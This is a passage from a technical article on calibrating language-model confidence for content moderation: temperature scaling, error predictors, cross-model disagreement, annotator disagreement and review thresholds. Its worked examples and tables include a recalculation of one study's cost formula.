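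Finally, the two studies calculated ECE differently. Liu and colleagues calculated it for each dataset and averaged the results, while Hu pooled seven benchmarks first, which lets opposite errors cancel. Before correction, Qwen2.5-7B had an average confidence of about 0.99 on both XSTest and BeaverTails, but it was right on about 90% of XSTest and 69% of BeaverTails. If a single temperature lowered its confidence to about 0.80 on both, the model would be underconfident by 10 points on XSTest and overconfident by 11 on BeaverTails, but the pooled ECE would still be low.

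It is safer for a platform to fit a separate correction for each model and policy than to fit one temperature across all its policies. It is also safer to test each correction on posts not used to fit it. In Shen's tests, the average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.157 with a single temperature and 0.072 with a separate temperature for each combination of model and task.

### Recalibrating verbalized confidence

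Temperature scaling also works for a probability the model states in its answer, but the software must first convert that probability to log-odds. *Calibrating Verbalized Probabilities for Large Language Models* (Wang, Szarvas and colleagues, 2024) shows the effect of skipping this step. If the model states 0.99 for one answer and 0.01 for the other, and the software treats these as logits, the difference is only 0.98 and the confidence falls to 0.73 before any correction. On film reviews, this mistake led to a best temperature of 0.31. A temperature below 1 normally means that a model was underconfident, but here the stated confidence was too high.

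With the conversion, temperature scaling lowered ECE for all three models on all three tasks when the models answered at a temperature of zero. The smallest drop was from 0.037 to 0.031, for Claude 2 on film reviews, and the largest was from 0.169 to 0.049, for Mixtral on emotions. A stated confidence of exactly 1 has infinite log-odds, so the software must replace it with a value like 0.995. No formula of this kind can distinguish between posts with the same stated confidence.

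### Training a model to give better confidence

Training can improve the order of the posts as well as the numbers, because it changes the confidence of each post individually. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, trained models to state better confidence by penalising the squared gap between the stated figure and the result, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model gives probability *q<sub>i</sub>* to writing the number *i* on a scale from 0 to 100, and *y* is the result, the penalty is:

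Σ *q<sub>i</sub>* × (*y* − *i*/100)<sup>2</sup>

The average penalty is lowest when the stated confidence equals the true chance of being right. For answers that are right 70% of the time, the average penalty is 0.21 at a stated confidence of 0.70, 0.25 at 0.90 and 0.30 at 1.00.

The training used 2,000 general-knowledge questions and took four minutes on four graphics processors. It cut Llama-3.1-8B's ECE on similar questions from 0.480 to 0.041. The model's average ECE over five datasets fell from 0.277 to 0.108, and the chance that a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one rose from 59% to 67%. Qwen2.5-7B's average ECE fell less, from 0.378 to 0.287.

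The choice of training data mattered here too. When Llama was trained on school mathematics instead, its ECE on the general-knowledge questions was 0.231. Training also lowered accuracy somewhat, for example from 71% to 67% on one reasoning dataset. A platform that cannot retrain its model could train a second one to assess the first one's answers. Li and colleagues did this for GPT-4o and lowered the average ECE from 0.164 to 0.097.

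None of these experiments involved moderation. Experiments on guard models are more directly relevant, but they tested a different kind of training. Pinneri and Louizos found that Llama Guard 3 8B could give very different scores to two polite refusals with the same meaning, so they trained guard models to score paraphrases alike. The training cut Llama Guard's ECE from 0.256 to 0.182, and adding temperature scaling cut it to 0.118. The training alone made the larger Granite Guardian model less well calibrated, but with temperature scaling its ECE fell to 0.045, about half its original value.

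It may also help to use a model that scores how well a text fits each label instead of predicting the label directly. LLaDA-Guard works this way, and *Safety Reconstructed* reports that it had an average ECE of 0.0875, the lowest of the guard models compared. LLaDA-Guard also made few errors with a confidence above 0.90, which a review threshold at that level would not send to human reviewers.

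## Combining several signals into one error predictor

No confidence signal tested so far was best in every setting, so a platform can combine several by training an error predictor. This is a small second model that takes several signals about one decision and estimates the probability that the decision is correct. Unlike temperature scaling, a predictor with several inputs can change the order of the review queue.

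The idea of an error predictor predates its use in moderation. *100 instances is all you need* (2024) describes "assessors", independent modules that predict from a question's features whether an AI system will answer it correctly. The *PredictaBoard* benchmark tests pairs of language models and assessors by the share of questions they reject at a given error tolerance. The error predictor that Bachar and colleagues built at the firm Zefr, with Reichman University and the Technion, uses the model's answer instead of the question.

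### Four answers instead of two

The model classifies each item by returning one of four codes:

- 0: no, the item does not fit the category
- 1: yes, it does
- 2: inconclusive, because evidence is missing
- 3: inconclusive, because the definition does not settle the case

Suppose the four codes for the post about excluding disabled children from public schools have probabilities of 0.50, 0.28, 0.07 and 0.15. The highest probability is 0.50, the margin between the top two is 0.22, and the entropy is 1.69 bits, about as much uncertainty as a choice between 3.2 equally likely answers. The predictor receives all of these figures for the four codes, and the same kinds of figures for the five most likely tokens of any kind. It also receives the model's stated confidence, both as a number from 0 to 100 and as one of five bands from "very low" to "very high".

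If the model gives an inconclusive answer (2 or 3), the software asks again and allows only 0 or 1, so there is always a verdict to check. The original answer becomes another input to the predictor. Bachar and colleagues suggest sending items with missing evidence to senior reviewers and using items with an unclear definition to improve the policy. They tested whether inconclusive answers help predict errors, but not whether the model gives the right reason for them. These answers made up less than 5% of the data.

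### From signals to one score

The predictor is a ridge regression, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If *f<sub>i</sub>* is the list of inputs for decision *i*, and *z<sub>i</sub>* is 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one, training finds the weights *w* and constant *b* that minimize:

(1/*N*) × Σ (*z<sub>i</sub>* − (*w* · *f<sub>i</sub>* + *b*))<sup>2</sup> + λ × (sum of the squared weights)

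The last term penalizes large weights. Without it, inputs that carry nearly the same information, such as entropy and the highest probability, could get large weights that cancel out on the training data but give poor predictions on new posts. Platt scaling or isotonic regression then turns the weighted sum of the inputs into a probability.

Each language model needs its own predictor because each makes different mistakes. The team trained on about 3,500 decisions for text and 800 for video. The platform in the running example has 1,000 labelled posts with 227 errors, but 200 of those were in posts it had already escalated. That leaves only 27 examples of the errors that its current signal misses, so it would probably need many more labels from the high-confidence bands.

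### Better on text, mixed on video

The text test used OpenAI's moderation dataset of 1,680 English texts, with a separate decision for each category of harm. The video test used 1,500 short videos in 12 languages, covering violence and injury, drugs and alcohol, and content for children. The table gives the chance that a right decision scores higher than a wrong one (AUC), where 50% is random. For single signals, it shows only the best result among the highest token probability, the top-two margin and entropy.

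| Model | Text, best single signal | Text, predictor | Video, best single signal | Video, predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 83.6% | 93.5% | 84.0% | 88.7% |
| gpt-4o | 90.5% | 90.6% | 85.0% | 84.4% |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 91.1% | 91.7% | 84.9% | 84.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 82.2% | 87.6% | 75.2% | 68.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 85.7% | 89.8% | 67.4% | 69.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 82.8% | 86.3% | 62.5% | 66.4% |
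| Qwen3-14B | 90.0% | 92.1% | 74.3% | 73.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | – | – | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | – | – | 70.8% | 70.7% |

On text, the predictor beat the best single signal for all seven models, though the gain for gpt-4o and gpt-4.1-mini was under one point. On video, it helped three of nine models and clearly hurt one. Each video test contained only 45 errors, so differences of a point or two mean little. The smaller video training set may also explain part of the weaker result.

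Bachar and colleagues tested which inputs mattered by removing one group at a time and retraining the predictor. On text, removing the token probabilities usually worsened performance the most. Removing stated confidence raised their cost measure by roughly 5% to 15%. The inconclusive answers mattered most for the two Flash-Lite models. The team left out signals from written reasoning because reasoning had inflated confidence.

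The gain for gpt-4o-mini would be valuable on the example platform. At the team's threshold, the predictor caught 70% of the errors in the text test and escalated 5.7% of the correct decisions. At the same rates, the platform would escalate 904 of its 10,000 posts, and 360 of those would be errors. A random 500 of the 904 would contain about 199 errors, close to the 200 assumed in the running example, which looked optimistic for a single signal. The top-two margin at its own threshold would escalate about 3,100 posts, and only 13% of them would be errors.

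Results could be worse in live moderation than on the test set. The team removed some correct decisions that closely resembled wrong ones, a common way to rebalance training data. But they appear to have done this before splitting off the test set, which would make the test easier.

### Recalculating the savings

Bachar and colleagues report that in the text test with gpt-4o-mini, moderation cost $38 with the predictor, $132 with the best single signal, and $127 with no review. They estimated the cost of an error from the customers a business would lose, and the cost of a review from reviewers' time and pay. A review cost about 0.64 times as much as an error.

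Their formula adds three amounts:

- the cost of an error, for each error that the system misses
- the cost of a review minus the cost of an error, for each error that it escalates
- the cost of a review, for each right decision that it escalates

This appears to count the benefit of a caught error twice. Catching an error already removes its cost from the first line, and the second line subtracts that cost again. A perfect predictor, which escalated every error and nothing else, would have a negative cost, meaning the platform would earn money by making mistakes and correcting them. The formula also doesn't match the paper's description of the cost as relative to always trusting the model, under which a negative figure could mean a saving. If the cost were measured that way, reviewing nothing would cost $0 instead of $127, and the formula would not include a cost for missed errors.

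The published tables contain enough information to redo the calculation. They give the number of escalations and two F1 scores, which combine the share of errors caught with the share of escalations that were errors. For gpt-4o-mini, the average F1 over right and wrong decisions is 82.31%, and the F1 for right decisions is 94.14%, so the F1 for errors must be 70.48%. This score equals twice the number of caught errors divided by the sum of all errors and all escalations:

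caught errors = 0.7048 × (150 + 148) / 2 = 105

The predictor therefore caught 105 of 150 errors, missed 45 and escalated 43 correct decisions. The total of 150 comes from the extended version of Bachar and colleagues' paper. The conference version gives 135, but 150 fits the tables for five of the seven models, each with 900 items. For these five, the printed formula also reproduces the published costs to within a dollar, at about $0.945 per error and $0.64 per review. The double credit therefore affected the published costs and is not just a misprint in the formula.

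A simpler formula for total cost is the number of missed errors times the cost of an error, plus the total number of reviews times the cost of a review. The next table applies this formula to the five models, keeping the paper's ratio of 0.64 and its $127 cost for no review. The recalculated figures do not come from Bachar and colleagues.

| Model | Errors caught (of 150) | Reviews | Published cost | Recalculated cost | Recalculated cost, best single signal |
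|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 105 | 148 | $38 | $118 | $207 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 123 | 212 | $45 | $138 | $160 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 111 | 227 | $77 | $156 | $199 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 108 | 162 | $41 | $123 | $160 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 119 | 238 | $69 | $155 | $183 |

The predictor still beats the best single signal for every model, by 14% to 43%. But the saving over no review shrinks from 70% to 7% for gpt-4o-mini and to 3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, and for the other three models, reviewing nothing would be cheaper. On video, reviewing costs more than it saves for all eight models whose counts are available from the tables.

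These results depend on the prices chosen. At the $0.945 and $0.64 that reproduce the published costs, the predictor saves money for only one of the five models, gpt-4o-mini, whose total falls from $142 without review to $137. A stricter threshold for the predictor might save more, because the team chose the current one with the original formula, which rewards escalation too much.

The savings are small mainly because reviews are so expensive in this example. By Chow's rule, a review at this price pays for itself only if the decision is more than 64% likely to be wrong. Of the decisions that the predictor escalated for gpt-4o-mini, 71% were wrong (105 of 148). With the same decisions and cheaper reviews, the picture changes:

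| Cost of a review relative to an error | No review | Predictor | Top-two margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | $127 | $118 | $207 |
| 0.40 | $127 | $88 | $140 |
| 0.20 | $127 | $63 | $84 |
| 0.05 | $127 | $44 | $42 |

If a review costs a fifth as much as an error, the predictor halves the total cost. If it costs a twentieth as much, the top-two margin is slightly better because the 12 additional errors it catches outweigh its 183 extra reviews. The paper's own test of different prices does not help here. In that test, gpt-4o-mini's relative cost falls from 78 to 38 and then rises to 178 as reviews become more expensive, but the cost of a fixed set of decisions can only rise.

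### Predicting errors from the content

An error predictor can also use a description of the content. *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (Rahman, Imran and Damevski, 2026) used a small model, Ministral-3 14B, to label conversations between programmers as toxic or not. In the same call, the model scored each conversation from 0 to 10 on eight features, such as hostility towards a person, hostility towards code, rising tension and signs of agreement. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, learned from 898 human-labelled conversations which combinations of scores were associated with wrong labels from the model.

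The forest flagged 80 conversations (8.9%), including 54 of the model's 78 errors (69%). Rising tension and subtle criticism were the most informative features, while open hostility towards a person added little, presumably because the model rarely gets those cases wrong. Flagging verdicts with low stated confidence caught only 14% of errors.

That comparison is less one-sided than it looks, because the published rates imply that the model made 78 errors in the test of the forest but only 42 in the test of stated confidence. The counts probably differ because the confidence scores came from a separate prompt. If reviewers correct every error they see, the forest leaves 24 errors after 80 reviews, and stated confidence leaves 36 after 15. A forest trained on the verdict and confidence from the separate prompt would leave 18 after 101 reviews. A platform should therefore compare the errors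 that remain after review, since a prompt that produces useful signals may also produce worse verdicts.

When Rahman and colleagues applied their predictor to more than 124,000 new conversations, it sent about 1.5% of them to human reviewers, compared with 8.9% in the test. A platform that planned its staffing from the test would have hired about six times as many reviewers as it needed.

### Asking a different model

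All the signals so far come from one model, so they can miss errors that the model makes confidently. A second model may not make the same errors. For yes/no verdicts, one of the two must be wrong whenever they disagree. If they are equally accurate, the first model will be wrong in half of their disagreements, however many errors they share. Suppose a second model also makes 515 errors on the platform's 10,000 posts, and 412 of them are the same. The models will then disagree on 206 posts. Reviewing those posts would catch 103 of the first model's errors, which is an excellent rate, but would miss the 412 shared errors.

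In the GitHub experiment, disagreement between two models was a worse guide to errors than random selection. Qwen3-14B disagreed with Ministral on 87 conversations, and Ministral was wrong on only 4 of them, while a random 87 would contain about 8 of its errors. Qwen was therefore wrong on the other 83. It also shared 74 of Ministral's 78 errors, so it made about twice as many errors as Ministral in total.

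Other experiments had much better results. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) tests a measure of surprise based on how likely a second model considers the first model's answer. For a one-token verdict, surprise is 1 divided by the probability the second model gives to that verdict. If the first model outputs 0 with a confidence of 0.97 and the second gives 0 a probability of 0.20, the surprise is 5. On multiple-choice knowledge questions, surprise ranked wrong answers above right ones 73% of the time on average, compared with 59% for the first model's own entropy.

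The second model did not need to be much stronger on those questions, and pairs of similar size from different developers gave some of the best results. A stronger second model did help on trivia questions. When Qwen2.5-7B checked Mistral-7B on trivia with reference text, surprise was worse than chance (42%), while Mistral's own entropy reached 85%. Gorbett and Jana attribute such failures to gaps in knowledge shared by both models. They did not test a second model weaker than the first, which was the situation on GitHub. Checking whether the two models gave the same answer worked about as well as surprise on the multiple-choice questions and far better on school mathematics.

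In *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues compared ten answers from one model with two answers from each of five models. Using five models was better on average at identifying wrong answers on all ten tasks, which included trivia, translation and summaries. It also helped with larger models on short factual questions, raising the score for identifying wrong answers from 59% to 70% for GPT-4o and from 53% to 58% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

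Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Verify when uncertain*, proposed calling a second model only when the first model's repeated answers show intermediate agreement, which saves calls. But Hamidieh and colleagues found that disagreement between models separated right from wrong answers best where the first model almost always gave the same answer. A platform that skips the second model on those posts would save money but have no other warning of errors there.

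These question-answering results may not transfer fully to moderation. Hamidieh and colleagues found that their method works best when models agree on right answers and give different wrong ones. If a moderation decision has only two possible verdicts, models that are all wrong give the same wrong answer.

Running one model under several prompts is a cheaper substitute for running several models. *Knowing When to Escalate* gave five copies of GPT-5.4-Nano different priorities, such as preventing harm or protecting free expression. The spread of their votes predicted disagreement among human annotators slightly better than one copy's stated confidence did (AUC of 0.66 versus 0.61), and a small model trained on 200 items to combine several signals reached 0.73. However, these scores measure prediction of human disagreement, not model error, and copies of one model may make the same mistakes.

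A platform can test a second model on its labelled posts before running it on all 10,000 a day. The platform needs to count how many of the first model's confident errors the second model gets right, and how many of the first model's correct decisions it gets wrong. If the second model gets enough of the confident errors right, the platform can add its probability as another input to the error predictor, which will learn from the labels how much weight to give it.

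## Telling disputed cases from mistaken ones

An error predictor learns from labels that mark each of the model's verdicts as right or wrong. Some posts don't fit these labels because competent reviewers with the same policy and information still reach different verdicts. Confidence can therefore be low because the model lacks something a reviewer would know, such as the meaning of a new insult or what the rest of the conversation was about, or because people disagree about the post. A reviewer with the missing knowledge can settle the first kind of case, but the verdict on a disputed post depends on which reviewer gets it.

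A confidence of 0.62 for the sentence about excluding disabled children from public schools could reflect a mistake by the model or a disputed case. The model may have failed to recognise a call for exclusion, or some reviewers may regard the sentence as an opinion about education policy. To find out which, a platform needs several independent labels for the same post. A soft label records the share of annotators who gave a certain label, while a hard label records only the majority verdict. If three of five annotators think the sentence breaks the rule, the hard label is 1 and the soft label is 0.6.

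### Twelve models and five annotators

*Is LLM an Overconfident Judge?* (Lu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve models, including GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3, on 10,753 tweets about Covid-19, US elections and Black Lives Matter. Five trained annotators had marked each tweet as offensive or not. The models received a definition of offensive language but no examples. A model's answer counted as correct when it matched the majority of the annotators.

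| Vote | Tweets | GPT-4o right | Average of twelve models | GPT-4o's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five to none | 4,535 | 94% | 87% | 274 |
| Four to one | 3,156 | 81% | 71% | 610 |
| Three to two | 3,062 | 60% | 57% | 1,228 |

Tweets that split the five annotators three to two make up 28% of the data and 58% of GPT-4o's errors. In 87% of its errors, at least one annotator agreed with the model. Larger models were not much better on disputed tweets. Llama 3 70B was 5.8 points more accurate than the 8B version on unanimous tweets but only 2.8 points more accurate on three-to-two tweets. The models also tended to flag disputed tweets. When three of the five annotators called a tweet acceptable, the models were right only 46% of the time.

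A manual review of 2,570 disputed tweets, cited by Lu and colleagues, found only 12 labelling errors, so careless labelling explains few of the split votes. The review attributed the disagreement to sensitive topics where the reader's own views matter in about 41% of the tweets, to swearing in 23%, and to missing context or incomplete text in 13%. A reviewer who can open the whole thread might settle many of the tweets in that last group, but probably few of those on sensitive topics.

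### How accurate a model could be

If a sixth annotator voted in the same proportions as the first five, they would match the majority on 60% of the three-to-two tweets, 80% of the four-to-one tweets and all of the unanimous ones. GPT-4o matched the majority on 60%, 81% and 94%, about as often as another annotator would have. This method slightly overestimates the sixth annotator's agreement, since five matching votes don't mean that everyone would agree.

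A model could do better than a single annotator by always giving the answer that most people would give. It would still not match every hard label, because five people are a small sample. If 60% of all possible annotators would call a tweet offensive, the majority of a five-person panel will call it offensive only 68% of the time.

Estimating the highest possible accuracy requires assuming how common each split of opinion is in the wider population. If all splits are equally common, a three-to-two majority has a 34% chance of being the minority view in that population. The last row of the next table uses this assumption and does not come from Lu and colleagues. The row above it shows results for their Llama 3 8B, trained on 5,400 of the labelled tweets and tested on separate ones.

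| | Five to none | Four to one | Three to two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another annotator, votes at face value | 100% | 80% | 60% |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 81% | 60% |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | 96% | 86% | 64% |
| Estimated ceiling | 98% | 89% | 66% |

The fine-tuned model is within about three points of the ceiling in every group. A team that looks for a better model because it sees 64% accuracy on disputed posts may be trying to predict who happened to be on the panel. It makes more sense to report accuracy separately for each level of agreement and to work on the errors in the unanimous group.

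### Whether the models were overconfident

To measure confidence, Lu and colleagues had eleven of the models label each tweet five times, at temperatures of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. They left out o1 because its temperature is fixed. Ideally, the share of a model's "offensive" answers would equal the soft label, but the models mostly gave the same answer each time. Even on tweets that split the annotators three to two, kappa between a model's own runs stayed above 0.75. The researchers conclude that the models are overconfident.

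Some of the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. GPT-4o's correlation with the soft labels fell from 0.81 on unanimous tweets to 0.23 on three-to-two tweets. But a three-to-two tweet's soft label can only be 0.4, if two annotators called it offensive, or 0.6, if three did. The correlation on these tweets therefore measures only whether the model said "offensive" more often when the majority did, which is another measure of accuracy. A model that always gave the same answer for a given tweet and was right 60% of the time would have a correlation of about 0.2 if the two labels were equally common.

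The choice of temperatures also raises the measured confidence. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.6 to "offensive" for a tweet, matching a three-to-two vote. Low temperatures favour the likelier answer, so on average 75% of its five answers would be "offensive", not 60%.

The evidence still suggests that GPT-4o was overconfident. Two runs of this ideal model would agree on only about 62% of such tweets, whereas a kappa of 0.75 means agreement on about 88% when both answers are equally common. The average squared gap between a model's share and the soft label also suggests overconfidence. On three-to-two tweets, GPT-4o's gap was 0.19, much closer to the 0.24 expected from a model with the same accuracy that never changed its answer than to the 0.01 expected from one that always gave a probability of 0.5.

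*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a post that 60% of people label one way and 40% the other. A model that predicts the majority label with 100% confidence has no calibration error, because that label counts as correct, but its confidence doesn't reflect the disagreement at all. Whether that is a fault depends on what the platform wants confidence to measure. A platform that relies on confidence alone will decide such posts automatically.

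### Does model uncertainty reveal disagreement?

More annotators per item make the test fairer, because the soft labels can then take many values. In *Your Model is Overconfident, and Other Lies We Tell Ourselves*, Mickus, Sinha and Vázquez (2025) used sentence pairs, each labelled by 100 people. The annotators decided whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. The team compared their disagreement with eleven measures of difficulty calculated from 29 models.

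The models' uncertainty matched human disagreement only loosely. On one set of sentence pairs, the correlation between the entropy of the human labels and the models' average entropy was 0.39 for the smaller models and 0.28 for the larger ones. On another set, the correlations were −0.01 and 0.13. Two ways of measuring human disagreement had a correlation of about 0.9 with each other, so noise in the human labels is unlikely to be the main reason for the weak match. All the models were small, with at most about a billion parameters, and a current model might do better.

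Measures that use the correct label tracked disagreement more closely, with correlations of up to 0.44, but a platform doesn't have the correct label for a new post. Anand, Mokhberian and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Blame the Data, Blame the Model*, found a correlation of 0.44 between annotator agreement and a classifier's confidence on the tweets that Lu and colleagues later used, but their measure has the same limitation. They defined confidence as the probability of the majority label, averaged over training, which nobody can calculate without knowing the majority label. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) also concludes, from several moderation datasets, that model uncertainty does not fully mirror human uncertainty. The two were more closely related in datasets where models rarely chose a label that no annotator had chosen.

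Disagreement between different models seems to be a better sign of a disputed post. On the three-to-two tweets, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 agreed with each other at a kappa of only 0.28, though models were consistent with themselves. On unanimous tweets, agreement between models was generally above 0.6. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) found a similar pattern with 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, on texts from 14 political science studies. In the seven studies where the human coders agreed most, two randomly drawn models gave different labels 7.5% of the time for texts on which all three coders agreed and 25% of the time for texts that split them.

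Even at a 25% disagreement rate, most pairs of models agree about a text that divided people, so a platform with only two models would miss most disputes. Weak models also disagree for reasons unrelated to the text. Nakamura and colleagues therefore advise leaving out any model that agrees with people much less than people agree with each other.

### Asking how people would vote

A platform can also ask the model directly about disagreement. Instead of requesting confidence in a verdict, the prompt might read:

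> What percentage of trained reviewers would say that this post violates the policy?

Ni and colleagues compared this kind of question with ten repeated answers to an ordinary labelling prompt. They used hate speech from the social network Gab, three emotion-labelling tasks and preferences between chatbot answers. In 95% of 120 comparisons, the direct question was better at identifying the items people disagreed on. Repeated answers were usually better at predicting the majority label, so a platform that wants both kinds of information should use both methods.

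The study also tested whether reasoning helps. It compared ordinary models, with and without an instruction to think step by step, to models trained to reason on problems with a single checkable answer. The table shows the average gap between the predicted and actual share of annotators, only for items on which at least a third of annotators disagreed with the majority. The prompts contained no examples.

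| Task | Ordinary model, immediate answer | Ordinary model, step by step | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.233 | 0.207 | 0.222 |
| Chatbot preference | 0.272 | 0.202 | 0.240 |
| Positive emotion | 0.294 | 0.237 | 0.260 |
| Negative emotion | 0.279 | 0.217 | 0.261 |
| Ambiguous emotion | 0.223 | 0.193 | 0.246 |

Ni and colleagues conclude that reasoning training makes models worse at predicting disagreement. The reasoning models did worse than ordinary models thinking step by step on all five tasks. They did better than ordinary models answering immediately on four tasks, but with examples in the prompt, they kept that advantage only on hate speech. Longer reasoning rarely helped. In 85% of the cases the team read, the reasoning models assumed that everyone would apply the guidelines the same way. The harm seems to come from the kind of training, since step-by-step reasoning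 itself was useful.

None of the averages in the table is good. On these items, the share of annotators choosing either label is between a third and two thirds, so a model that always answered 50% would be off by at most 0.167. The models favored one label too strongly, even when prompted to consider disagreement. All the models tested are from early 2025 or before, so the test is worth repeating on a current one.

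### Training on soft labels

*CROWD-CALIBRATOR* (Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to build disagreement into selective prediction. It lets a classifier decide a case only if its probabilities are close to an estimate of how a crowd would vote. For hate speech, the estimate comes from small networks that each imitate one annotator who had labelled more than 2,000 posts. On familiar data, this method did about as well as an ordinary confidence threshold. At 90% accuracy, the classifier decided 69.8% of cases with the crowd estimate and 69.3% without it.

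It did better on three hate speech datasets that the classifier had not seen in training. On one of them, average accuracy over all coverages rose from 57% to 73%. But the team reported results for whichever group of imitated annotators worked best on each dataset, so a platform that has to choose a group in advance should expect a smaller gain. Training the classifier itself on soft labels slightly improved its calibration and slightly worsened its error ranking. Those labels came from at most five votes per post, so they only roughly estimate how a larger crowd would vote.

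Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, trained two models with 8 billion parameters to state a confidence that matches the share of annotators who agree with the verdict. The models first learned from examples with a label, an explanation and a confidence figure. Tweets with high agreement counted more towards learning the label, and disputed tweets counted more towards learning to explain why people might disagree. Reinforcement learning then rewarded good explanations and a small gap between stated and actual shares:

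reward for confidence = 1 − |stated share − actual share|

For Qwen-3 on the same tweet dataset, training cut the average gap from 0.27 to 0.16 and raised the correlation with the soft labels from 0.58 to 0.75. Accuracy also rose, from 67% to 84%, which would improve both measures by itself, because both get worse when the model gives the larger share to the wrong label. A model with about 84% accuracy that gave every tweet a confidence of 0.80 would have a gap of about 0.20. The drop from 0.20 to 0.16 is therefore a better estimate of what the model learned about disagreement than the full drop from 0.27. Simpler training on the same kind of examples, without the special weighting and the reinforcement learning, had already reduced the gap to 0.17.

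The skill transferred poorly between tasks. Training the model on sarcasm lowered its correlation on offensive tweets from 0.58 to 0.53. A platform that wants such a model will probably need thousands of its own posts with several labels each. With that much data, a much smaller classifier may be enough. In Ni and colleagues' tests on hate speech, a fine-tuned DeBERTa model was better than any of the large models at predicting which posts divided people (a correlation of 0.55 against at most 0.46).

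Training only on disputed posts gives lower overall accuracy than training on a mix. When Lu, Ma and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on three-to-two tweets alone, the squared gap on such tweets fell from 0.23 to 0.17, but overall accuracy was 74%. An equal mix of all three levels of agreement gave 84% accuracy but left the gap almost unchanged, at 0.22.

### What to do with a disputed post

Before choosing a remedy, a platform should find out how many of its escalated posts are disputed. It could have five reviewers judge each of 200 escalated posts with the full conversation visible. This would take 1,000 reviews, or two days of capacity. Posts on which the reviewers agree are not disputed, and the model lacked something it needed to judge them.

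Asking each reviewer how sure they are helps to separate differences of opinion from uncertainty, as Alacam, Hoeken and colleagues (2025) show in *Disentangling Subjectivity and Uncertainty for Hate Speech Annotation and Modeling using Gaze*. A three-to-two split among confident reviewers suggests a real difference of opinion, while five hesitant votes suggest that the reviewers are missing information too. *Knowing When to Escalate* cautions that annotator disagreement is only a stand-in for review priority and does not directly measure ambiguity or a conflict of values.

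A panel of several reviewers can vote on each disputed post. The table shows how often a panel would reach the verdict that most reviewers favour, assuming its members vote independently.

| Share of all reviewers who favour the verdict | One reviewer | Panel of three | Panel of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 65% | 68% |
| 80% | 80% | 90% | 94% |

Panels help least with the most disputed posts. A panel of three can stop when the first two reviewers agree, but a post that splits reviewers 60/40 still takes about 2.5 reviews on average. If 100 of the 500 escalated posts were like this, panels would use half of the daily capacity to get about five more of them right than single reviewers would. Panels are better suited to posts with a clear majority view that a single reviewer might miss, and to the few disputed posts where the decision has serious consequences.

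A warning label or reduced visibility does less harm than removal if many people end up rejecting the decision. Suppose that wrongly removing a post and wrongly leaving it up each do 1 unit of harm, and that a warning label does 0.3 units whether or not the post is a violation. If 60% of reviewers see a violation, and each view counts equally, the average harm is 0.4 for removal, 0.6 for leaving the post up, and 0.3 for the label. With these values, the label does the least harm whenever between 30% and 70% of reviewers see a violation. It would be a poor choice for a possible threat of violence, where leaving the post up could do far more than 1 unit of harm. The platform also needs a decent estimate of the split. With a typical error of 20 percentage points, a predicted 60% could really be 80%, and removal would then do less harm than the label.

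A clearer policy can settle every post of the same kind, whereas a panel or a warning label deals with one post at a time. If reviewers split over the sentence about disabled children, the policy could define a call for exclusion to include saying that a protected group should be barred from a public service, even if the post does not urge anyone to act. One way to find gaps in the policy is to look for posts that get the answers Bachar and colleagues' system reserves for unclear definitions. Another is to look for posts on which capable models disagree.

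Results differ on how much a clearer rule helps. Ross, Rist and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, showed one of two groups of internet users a definition of hate speech. Those who saw it partly aligned their opinions with it, but agreement remained very low. Nakamura and colleagues gave coders much more detailed instructions, with explicit rules for what to include and exclude and guidance for mixed cases. On the one task they revised, agreement among the three human coders rose from 0.27 to 0.64 on a scale similar to kappa.

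The difference in detail probably explains much of the contrast, and Ross and colleagues concluded that raters need fuller instructions. But the three coders in the newer study also wrote it, and they applied the revised rules to texts they had already coded. Reviewers who did not write the rules would probably agree less. Most of the recent models agreed more with people under the revised rules, but Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B agreed less. A platform that uses a small model should therefore retest it after adding detail to a policy.

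Some posts will stay disputed under any wording. For these, Nakamura and colleagues recommend counting all ambiguous items first as negative, then as positive, and reporting the resulting range. Suppose 100 of the 300 daily violations in the running example are disputed, as are 100 of the posts counted as acceptable. The base rate is then anywhere from 2% to 4%. The base-rate correction lowered the example flag's confidence from 0.95 to 0.37, but with this range the corrected confidence could be anywhere from 0.28 to 0.44.

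## Setting the threshold

The threshold determines which posts the model decides alone. A platform can set it based on costs, the number of posts its staff can review, or a maximum error rate it has promised. In the running example, the model is wrong on about 40% of the 500 posts where its confidence is below 0.90, 12% of the 2,000 posts where it is between 0.90 and 0.98, and 1% of the 7,500 posts where it is above 0.98. The table shows where each method would put the threshold if 0.90 and 0.98 were the only choices and reviewers corrected every error in the posts they reviewed.

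| Method | What the platform fixes | Threshold | Reviews a day | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | A review costs $0.50 and an error $5 | 0.98 | 2,500 | 75 |
| Capacity | 500 reviews a day | 0.90 | 500 | 315 |
| Guarantee | At most 3% of automatic decisions are wrong | 0.98 | 2,500 | 75 |

### Thresholds from costs

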